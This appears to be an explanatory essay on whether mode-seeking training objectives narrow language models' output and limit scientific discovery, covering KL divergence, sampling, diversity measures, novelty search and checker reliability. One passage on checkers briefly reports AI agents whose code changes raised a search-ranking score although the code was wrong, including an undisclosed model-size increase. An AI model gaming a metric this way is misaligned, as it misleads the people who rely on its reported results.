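# Does Mode-Seeking in Trained Language Models Limit Open-Ended Discovery?

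## What mode-seeking is and what open-ended discovery requires

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers first train it to predict a large body of existing writing, then tune it towards answers that people or automatic checks approve. Mode-seeking is the tendency of some training objectives to concentrate probability on one or a few answers, the "modes" or peaks of a distribution, and leave little for others that may be just as good. Users notice the effect when a chatbot keeps telling the same joke or recommending the same film. This does little harm for many purposes, but discovery in science and mathematics often needs an answer that few people would have given. Researchers disagree about whether models with this tendency can keep finding such answers.

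### Sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers tune these models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

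In sampling, a program writes an answer by repeatedly drawing a token at random, in proportion to the model's next-token probabilities, and adding it to the text. Two runs from the same prompt can differ from the first token and produce different answers, so the model defines a distribution over whole answers, which may be wide or narrow.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which z is the raw score of each token before its conversion into a probability:

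P(token v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the program samples from the model's unchanged probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and as T approaches zero the program always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more uniform. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

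Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more varied but less reliable. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured this effect in four models with questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate followed one of two curves. If the model's answer at zero temperature was right, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If that answer was wrong, the model needed some randomness to reach the right one, so the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell as the output turned to nonsense.

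### The stages of training

Likelihood training, also called pretraining, comes first. Developers adjust the model to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in a large part of what people have published. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Part of that change comes from instruction tuning, in which developers apply the same likelihood objective to sample questions with good answers.

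The next stage is preference fine-tuning, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference r_A − r_B. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers subtract from the score a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

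Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known result, or runs the model's code against tests. RLVR began on a small scale. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 such prompts after about a million preference pairs, by Lambert's account, whereas the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model around a large RLVR run. Leading models now go through many rounds of training that mix these methods.

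### Forward and reverse KL divergence

All of these stages move one probability distribution towards another, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they match, and it depends on the order in which one takes them. Let p be the target and q the model:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

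The forward sum takes its weights from the target. If the target contains an answer, the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for that answer approaches zero. Minimising forward KL is therefore mode-covering, meaning that it spreads the model over everything the target contains. The reverse sum takes its weights from the model. Reverse KL is mode-seeking because an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the sum, however common it is in the target, while an answer that the model gives and the target lacks adds a large penalty. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) offers a mnemonic in which forward goes with the full range of the target and reverse with a restricted range.

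Suppose a question has two good answers, A and C, and a poor one, B. The target gives A and C almost half the probability each. There are only two models to choose from, one with a single peak and one that gives all three answers equal probability. With natural logarithms, the divergences are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
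| One-peak model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the even model. The one-peak model scores high mainly because of answer C, which adds 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01), or 1.93, while answer A lowers the total slightly. Reverse KL is lower for the one-peak model. Its neglect of C barely affects the score because its own weight on C is only 0.01, whereas giving the poor answer B a third of the time adds 1.17 to the even model's score. Both models are flawed, since the even model gives a poor answer one time in three and the one-peak model almost never gives C.

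The two directions disagree here because neither candidate can match the target. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) makes the general point that, over all possible distributions, forward and reverse KL are both minimized by the target itself, and their minima differ only when the candidates are restricted. Because a large language model is a very flexible candidate, we need experiments, not just the formulas, to determine how much the direction matters in practice.

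### Which stages seek modes

Likelihood training is mode-covering in principle. Forward KL is the sum of the likelihood loss and a term that depends only on the training text, so minimising the loss minimises forward KL. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that, when a model is trained on example answers, the range of the learned distribution contains the range of the examples. If three writers in ten would continue a sentence in an odd way, the best predictor gives the odd continuation a probability of 0.3. Critics often blame next-word prediction for the sameness of model output, but learning to predict likely words does not require a model to always give the most likely answer.

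A base model learns to cover text people have already written, which doesn't guarantee that it covers what nobody has written yet. Its outputs can also lose their variety in use, because most commercial interfaces sample by default at a temperature below 1 or cut off the less probable tokens, as *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Reinforcement learning runs in the other direction. Its usual objective is

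expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the model to a particular target, namely the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the equivalence as an exact identity. It holds whether the reward comes from a reward model or a program, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) accordingly describes RLVR as an implicit use of reverse KL.

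Reverse KL appears twice in this account, and discussions often confuse the two. The penalty term is itself a reverse KL divergence to the starting model, and in practice it keeps the trained model close to that starting model. In the planning experiments of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the variety of outputs fell continuously without the penalty. The penalty preserved some of that variety but reduced accuracy on the training problems.

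*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the common explanation, that the narrowing happens because that penalty is mode-seeking, and recommends other divergences. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) replies that the direction of the divergence is secondary. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the tilted target itself tends to have a single peak, so a model that matched it perfectly would still be narrow.

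Mode-seeking also differs from forgetting what a model knew outside its new task. In experiments that Lambert describes, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning, a mode-seeking method, disturbed older skills less than supervised training did when both reached the same level of skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already gives with some probability, so its updates keep the model close to its starting distribution.

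### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode-seeking is a property of a training objective. Mode collapse is the observed result in which a model repeatedly gives nearly the same answer where many good answers exist. A mode-seeking objective can cause little collapse, and collapse can have other causes, such as human raters who favour familiar-looking text.

*Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that the problem persists because tuning improves the single answer that a casual user sees, while the loss shows only across many answers to the same request. The essay also argues that collapse makes the temperature setting nearly useless. The one-peak model above illustrates part of the difficulty. At a temperature of 2, its probability for the neglected good answer C rises from 0.01 to about 0.08, but its probability for the poor answer B rises by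 the same amount. Raising the temperature only flattens the distinctions that a model still makes, so it cannot restore the one between B and C that training erased.

Mode collapse is different from model collapse, a gradual decline across generations of models. Model collapse happens when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones, so that rare material drops out of the training text and errors accumulate. Mode collapse can occur in a single model trained only on human writing. Each can still contribute to the other. Branwen observes in his essay that even models without preference tuning now imitate ChatGPT's habits, because so much of its output has entered the material that other developers use.

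### How researchers measure variety

The basic measure of spread is entropy, which *Control the Temperature* (2025) defines for the next token as

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In the three-answer example, it is 0.11 for the one-peak model, 0.74 for the target and 1.10 for the even model. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers: about 1.1, 2.1 and 3. But entropy over tokens is a poor guide to entropy over ideas, because a model can phrase one idea in many ways.

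Measures that compare wording take little compute, but they have a similar weakness because they count a paraphrase as something new. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives one such measure, distinct-n, as the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of such sequences. A related score, Self-BLEU, rises with the overlap in wording between a model's answers.

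Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close answers are in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The researcher then averages the cosine of the angle between vectors over all pairs of answers, where 1 means the same direction. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) computes this average both within one model and between different models, because trying a second model doesn't help a user who wants a new idea if it offers the same one.

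An embedding similarity score means little, however, without a baseline of answers that people agree are different. Jiang and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) reported that answers to the same prompt were very similar, both within and across models. Their baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) objected that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. They measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remained under the stricter comparison.

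The most direct approach is to count distinct ideas. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to group the ten answers to each prompt. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the held-out pairs, so any single count could be wrong. The benchmark also has a second score, which credits only new answers and weights them by quality. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, the most of the twenty models tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.88 but scored higher than Llama when quality was included.

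The number of distinct ideas measured in a set of responses depends on which responses are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all responses, but it fell to 1.86 when they excluded responses that listed several metaphors. A model that lists several metaphors can produce the rarer comparisons, though one that gives a single metaphor per response may never reach them.

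Where a checker exists, meaning a program, proof assistant or measurement that tells whether an answer works, a researcher can ask directly whether repeated attempts pay off. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@100 of about 63%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that inserting a measured success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate. They instead drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one success:

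pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems in one attempt and 70.2% within 100. For one smaller version the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

Pass@k can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50% on pass@1, but with ten attempts per problem, the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. However, pass@k detects variety only if it helps the model reach a correct answer, so a model that finds the same proof in all ten attempts scores the same as one that finds ten different proofs.

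### Open-ended discovery and three tasks

Discovery asks for more than variety, as random text is varied too. The most widely used formal account comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, theorems or successive versions of a game-playing program. Using everything up to time t, the observer tries to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time T, and the error is the loss ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence meets two conditions:

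- Novelty: for any fixed t, there is always a still later artifact with a higher expected loss, so what the observer has learned by then never suffices.
- Learnability: for any given artifact, the expected loss falls as the observer sees more of the history before it.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns that the picture is uniform noise and then has nothing more to learn. A television that switches at intervals to an arbitrary new kind of noise keeps surprising the observer but fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Similarly, a collapsed language model fails on novelty once the observer has learned its few answers. Sampling at a very high temperature doesn't fix this, because it makes the model's output random like the static.

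Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended within its game because it kept finding strategies that experts thought improbable, and players who studied its games improved. Their second example is AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty levelled off after about a month of training. In 2024 they judged that language models and similar systems were not yet open-ended, partly because developers trained them on fixed datasets. They also thought such models could supply the broad sense of what people find interesting that older open-ended programs lacked.

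This definition accounts for what is interesting only through the observer's choice of loss. For science and invention, it helps to make value explicit. Open-ended discovery here means continuing to produce results that are both new and valuable, and it includes choosing which questions to pursue. It covers three tasks that narrow output affects quite differently, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

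Some problems are already stated and have a checker, such as a test suite or proof assistant, that can easily reject failures. One success is enough, so pass@k is the natural measure. A model's narrowness hurts only if its favoured approach is wrong and the right one has become too rare to turn up. If the right approach has a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand attempts will find it about 63% of the time. If the probability is one in a billion, hardly any sampling budget is large enough to make finding it likely.

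When ideas take a long time to check, both their quality and the number of distinct ideas matter. A laboratory that needs months to test a hypothesis can test only a few. If a model's ten proposals contain only two distinct ideas, eight are redundant. Sampling more adds proposals for people to read but doesn't help them identify the best one.

**Choosing the question.** No prompt fixes the range of good answers, and the value of a choice may become clear only years later. AlphaGo did not have to choose a question, because people had invented the game and its rules. Hughes and colleagues note that self-play like AlphaGo's cannot by itself produce science that combines insights from distant fields. Similarity between models matters most here. If many research groups consult different models and get the same few questions, the other questions go unexamined, however well each group solves its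 own.

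## The case that trained models cannot get far from the typical answer

The case for a limit on discovery combines arguments that several critics have made separately. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Developers train a language model to produce text like what people have already written, and then to produce answers that people or automatic checks approve.
2. Discoveries are improbable given past text, and the early work that leads to them often looks unpromising. Both kinds of training therefore leave them little probability.
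3. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so they miss the same discoveries and cannot correct one another.
4. Running more copies, or running them for longer, therefore mostly buys repetition.

Some of the people whose arguments make up this case expect AI to make important discoveries if developers build it differently, so the case is not against AI in general.

### Sutton on novelty and evaluation

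Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, argued in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from May 2026, that the output of generative AI is never both new and good at the same time. Generative AI here means systems that learn from many examples to produce similar ones. Sutton compared their output to the research in an old joke, where a reviewer calls the work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He reasoned that such a system has several options at each choice it makes while writing. If it follows the training data, the result may be good, but the quality comes from the people who produced the data. If it chooses randomly, the result may be new, but nothing makes it good.

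For most uses he sees no harm in this, since nobody wants a summary to add facts that aren't in the source. Science and mathematics, however, need discovery, which he breaks into variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning trying many things, seeing which work and keeping the best. Natural selection and reinforcement learning both work this way. A model that has only learned from examples (supervised learning) produces variation but cannot evaluate it, so it retains nothing. A user who asks for several pictures and keeps the best one supplies the missing evaluation.

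Sutton exempts many systems from this criticism. He credits AlphaGo and AlphaZero in board games, GT Sophy in simulated car racing, AlphaFold in protein structure, AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming with results that are both novel and good. He adds that developers have extended some language models beyond supervised learning, and that his limit applies only to the extent that a model relies on supervised learning alone. AlphaFold is therefore an awkward example, because its developers used supervised learning, training it mainly on known protein structures. Sutton ends by urging scientists to give AI systems explicit goals so that they can participate fully in discovery. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, a press account of the talk, notes that nobody yet knows how far such systems can go beyond games, programming and other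 easily tested tasks.

The claim that a model's output is never both new and good is too strong. Sutton says that useful variation is always partly informed and partly blind, since a good scientist does not choose theories at random. A model that draws at random from a set of sensible next steps produces that mixture, so some of its output can be both new and good. Sutton's claim about evaluation is easier to defend. A new idea "flickers away and is lost" if nothing recognises its value, however often the model produces it.

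Sutton argues that language models lack an evaluator, not that their range of output is narrow. He favours reinforcement learning because it supplies both evaluation and retention. But when its objective is mode-seeking, reinforcement learning can also reduce the variation among the outputs to be evaluated.

### Improbable texts and improbable approaches

The weakest step in the case is the claim that discoveries are improbable given past text, because it confuses the probability of a text with the probability of the idea it expresses. Suppose a model writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The model will almost certainly never write that exact answer again, even though every token in it was the most likely choice. Any long text is improbable in this way, so the low probability of a discovery's exact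 wording doesn't show that the model is unlikely to express the idea.

The relevant quantity is the probability of the approach, which adds up all the ways of writing it:

P(approach) = Σ P(text), over every text that carries out the approach

Likely steps can also combine into something new. A proof may be one that nobody has written before, even though every move in it is common. Suppose such a proof takes ten moves, and the model makes the right move 50% of the time at each step. It then completes the proof in about 0.1% of attempts. If tuning narrows the distribution so that the model makes the right move 90% of the time, it completes the proof in about 35% of attempts.

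The proof is much harder to find if it depends on a move that the model rarely makes. If nine of the moves still have a probability of one half but the tenth has a probability of one in a million, only about one attempt in 500 million succeeds. Being good at the other nine moves cannot make up for this. So the sceptical claim is partly right, because training can give a whole approach too little probability even if the approach is easy to describe.

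The history of peptic ulcers shows how an approach can become rare. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) recounts how researchers long debated whether excess stomach acid or a bacterial infection caused ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on that hypothesis nearly stopped. In the 1980s, Marshall and Warren showed that the bacterial hypothesis was correct. "Bacteria cause ulcers" is a short sentence of ordinary words, but a model trained on 1960s medical literature would probably have given little weight to a research programme based on it.

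A language model trained on the texts of the late nineteenth century would also have learned from the few people who thought powered flight was possible, because likelihood training is mode-covering. It could also have proposed a wing design without judging that the design would probably work. Felin and Holweg, whose argument Singer and Garzino Demo report, therefore overstate the problem when they say such a model would have concluded, like most experts, that powered flight was impossible. The greater danger comes from later training, if raters who share the majority view reward answers that agree with it.

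### Stepping stones

Even a rater who wants a discovery may reward the wrong intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that ambitious goals often depend on stepping stones, intermediate results that do not look like progress. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, which looks like moving away from the goal.

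They tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and an evolutionary program repeatedly made random changes to the networks and bred from those with the highest scores. In one version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the goal. In the other version, called novelty search, it scored well if it finished far from where other robots had finished:

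ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's finishing point and the μᵢ are the k nearest finishing points from the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Novelty search used the goal's location only to determine when to stop.

The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal, and the real route first led away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. The version that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 3, and choosing robots at random solved it in 4. Robots in the goal-directed version collected in the dead ends because every route out lowered their score. Under novelty search, a dead end stopped earning a reward once enough robots had been there.

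*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that a more ambitious objective gives a less informative signal about which way to go. Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* asks whether setting any goal in advance does hidden harm, citing Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images without a set goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) use the same idea to argue against the creativity of current AI. One of their examples is YouTube, which began as a video dating site. They also argue that current AI systems can often recognise a good solution but produce a mediocre one when generating from scratch.

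The maze results also show that novelty search works poorly without constraints. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the goal-directed version. A robot could now score high for novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search also depended on how novelty was defined, and it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs when the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different places could count as the same. Sampling from a language model at a very high temperature poses a similar problem, because the text can be novel without being useful.

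These experiments did not involve language models, and how well their results apply to them depends on what the training rewards. They apply closely if people or a program score each intermediate result and discard the ones that look bad. They apply less closely to RLVR that checks only the final answer. Such training does not penalise an unusual route to the right answer, but it does not reward partial progress along one either. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing about which came closest.

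### Copies of one model

A research community can keep an unpopular approach alive because its members differ. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo see three benefits in such differences. People with different methods explore more possible solutions, and their disagreements stop the community from settling too early on a misleading result. The community can also divide its labour, with some members staying close to the evidence while others take risks. It is hard for one person to do both at once. Singer and Garzino Demo use this division to explain the Wright brothers' success, saying that the two could pursue a long shot because most of their colleagues were more cautious.

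Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that one model can provide these benefits by criticising its own answers, because the criticism comes from the same distribution that produced the error. If the model's training data lacked information about a chemical interaction, its criticism will generally lack that information too. The same objection applies to "mixture of experts" models, which route each token to a few of many specialised parts, because developers train all the parts together on one objective. They think higher temperatures and assigned roles, such as economist or political theorist, do add some useful variety. But they expect errors to be least correlated among models with different training data or architectures, and they are optimistic about what teams of such models could discover.

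Their formal support comes partly from a well-known theorem that Hong and Page published in 2004, in a paper titled *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The paper models people who take turns improving a shared solution, each with a fixed method. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example, shown here with two of its three solvers. Each solver either replaces the current solution with a better one or leaves it alone.

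| Current solution | Value | Solver 1 gives | Solver 2 gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a |
| b | 1/2 | b | c |
| c | 3/4 | d | c |
| d | 1 | d | d |

Over the four starting points, solver 1 reaches an average value of 3/4 and solver 2 reaches 11/16, so solver 1 is better alone. But if solver 1 starts from a, it stops at b, and so would every copy of it. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and from there solver 1 can reach the highest value. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers outperforms a group of the best ones, which in their theorem are all copies of the single best solver.

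Romaniega objects that Hong and Page's theorem assumes its most striking result. It requires that a solver can never improve on its own output, so "one million Einsteins" can do no more than one. The theorem also doesn't really compare diversity with ability, because a random group of the size that the proof uses will almost surely include the best solver. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, had already called the original argument fundamentally flawed. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, found that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

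Language models do not meet the theorem's condition. Two runs of one model can take different routes from the same prompt, and a second run can improve on the first run's draft. The theorem therefore cannot show that extra copies of a model are useless. The copies' shared training is better evidence that they have the same blind spots.

Other models of group research do not depend on this assumption. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulated scientists who learn from their own and their colleagues' experiments. In some conditions, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, because early misleading evidence did not reach everyone, but it also took longer to agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reviewed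 several families of such models and also found that groups reach better solutions to hard problems if something keeps their solutions diverse for a while. In one family, a successful recipe becomes an ingredient for later ones, much like a stepping stone. Populations that worked in small groups with occasional contact could outperform those that shared everything at once.

Smaldino and colleagues note that the benefit can disappear when a problem is simple enough for trial and error. The models also assume a well-specified problem and members who agree on which of two solutions is better, so they provide little evidence about choosing which question to study.

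If the missing approach is too rare for any realistic number of runs to reach, more computation only produces repetition. Every copy of the model then misses the same approach, and a different model will help only if it has different gaps. Even the best models may share the same gaps. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* points out that top performers on a task tend to resemble one another, because the most effective search methods are often similar.

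## The case that variety can be recovered or is not the scarce ingredient

People who doubt that narrow output limits discovery give two replies, either of which could be right even if the other is wrong. Researchers who study repeated sampling argue that unusual answers keep some probability after training, so a program can find them by drawing many answers and checking each one. AI companies and some forecasters argue that research mostly lacks reliable work and good judgement about what to try, rather than variety.

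### The cost of finding a rare answer

Suppose each independent attempt is right with probability p, and a user wants at least one right answer with probability c. Solving the pass@k formula for k gives the number of attempts needed:

k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − c) / p

If each independent attempt succeeds with a small probability p, a 63% chance of at least one success takes about 1/p attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. The last column below uses a price of $0.0072 per attempt, which *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gives for a cheap model's attempt at fixing a software bug.

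| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 63% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost of a 63% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $7.20 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | $7,200 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | $7.2 million |

If tuning cuts the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, the search costs a thousand times as much, but $7,200 is still a small price for an important result. The reply fails only when the probability is too low for the available budget, as one in a billion would be for most problems.

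Brown and colleagues tested such budgets by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs in one attempt and 56% within 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in one. The share of problems solved often grew by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with the 2025 explanation that success rates vary enormously between problems, so each larger budget solves another group of hard ones.

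The eight Pythia models were an exception, failing every contest problem even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. In principle, a language model gives every text a probability above zero, so unlimited sampling would eventually produce any answer. But the answer may not appear within a realistic number of samples, and it may never appear if the sampling program excludes improbable tokens.

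Lambert's "elicitation" view gives a reason to expect useful answers to survive tuning. It holds that post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining) mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small model OLMoE from 35 to 48 by changing little except the post-training. But Lambert thinks this view fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning used to train leading models. Heavier training can add abilities, but it could also do more to keep rare approaches from appearing.

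Instead of making more attempts, a user can also try to raise each attempt's chance of success, for instance with Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks the model for several answers and their probabilities.

### What the checker has to do

The other condition is a checker that can pick out the right answer. Brown and colleagues found that, on a set of mathematics problems, the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a right answer at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model instead of a checker, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote returns the model's most frequent answer, which is its mode, so it discards the rare answers that the extra sampling was meant to find.

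An imperfect checker also becomes less useful as the right answer becomes rarer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

(1 − α) × ε / ρ

where α is the share of all answers that are right, ε is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ is the share of all answers that it accepts. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If one attempt in a thousand is right, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. If one in a million is right, 99.99% are wrong. For even half of the accepted answers to be right, the checker's error rate must be about as low as the probability of a right answer. When human experts re-examined accepted answers for the same paper, they found more errors among those that had taken more attempts to obtain.

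Proof assistants come close to this standard. Software tests often do not, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites a 2024 finding that the best number of attempts is often small because some faulty programs pass the tests. Wu and Hsieh (2026) describe a similar problem in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, in which AI agents improved a travel website's search ranking. Some of the agents' changes raised the score even though the code was wrong, for example because it included an undisclosed increase in the ranking model's size.

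This reply is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, and the AI systems behind several 2026 proofs had good checkers. Even there, a checker cannot help if none of the model's attempts is correct. Most of the remaining failures in the main software experiment of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) were of this kind, and the paper concludes that only changing how the model generates proposals could fix them.

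### Reliability over many steps

The second reply starts from the length of research projects. If a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the whole project succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn this around in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the longest project, H, that a model completes with probability s:

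H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Small gains in reliability make much longer projects possible, so narrowing towards good steps, as in the ten-move proof described earlier, helps more in longer projects.

Sinha and colleagues tested reliability with a task that needs no ideas. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked the model to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes of their own. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, and OpenAI's GPT-5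 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Real projects do not follow the formula closely, because agents can correct mistakes and one mistake can cause others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, treats the formula as a useful baseline but finds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that catching the first error matters more than making fewer errors.

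Agents often have the information they need to catch their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, evidence of the mistake appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A language model classified the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that many failures come from poor judgement about evidence rather than a lack of alternatives.

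One objection is that reliability helps only within an approach the model has already chosen. This objection is decisive only when training has nearly eliminated the right approach. Suppose a project needs one unusual choice followed by 99 routine steps. A varied model makes the unusual choice 10% of the time and gets each routine step right 90% of the time, so it succeeds about once in 340,000 attempts. A narrower model makes the unusual choice only 0.1% of the time but gets each routine step right 99% of the time, so it succeeds about once in 2,700. In this example, tuning could make the unusual choice about 12,500 times rarer than in the varied model before the narrower model lost its advantage.

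### Conventional work with a few unusual combinations

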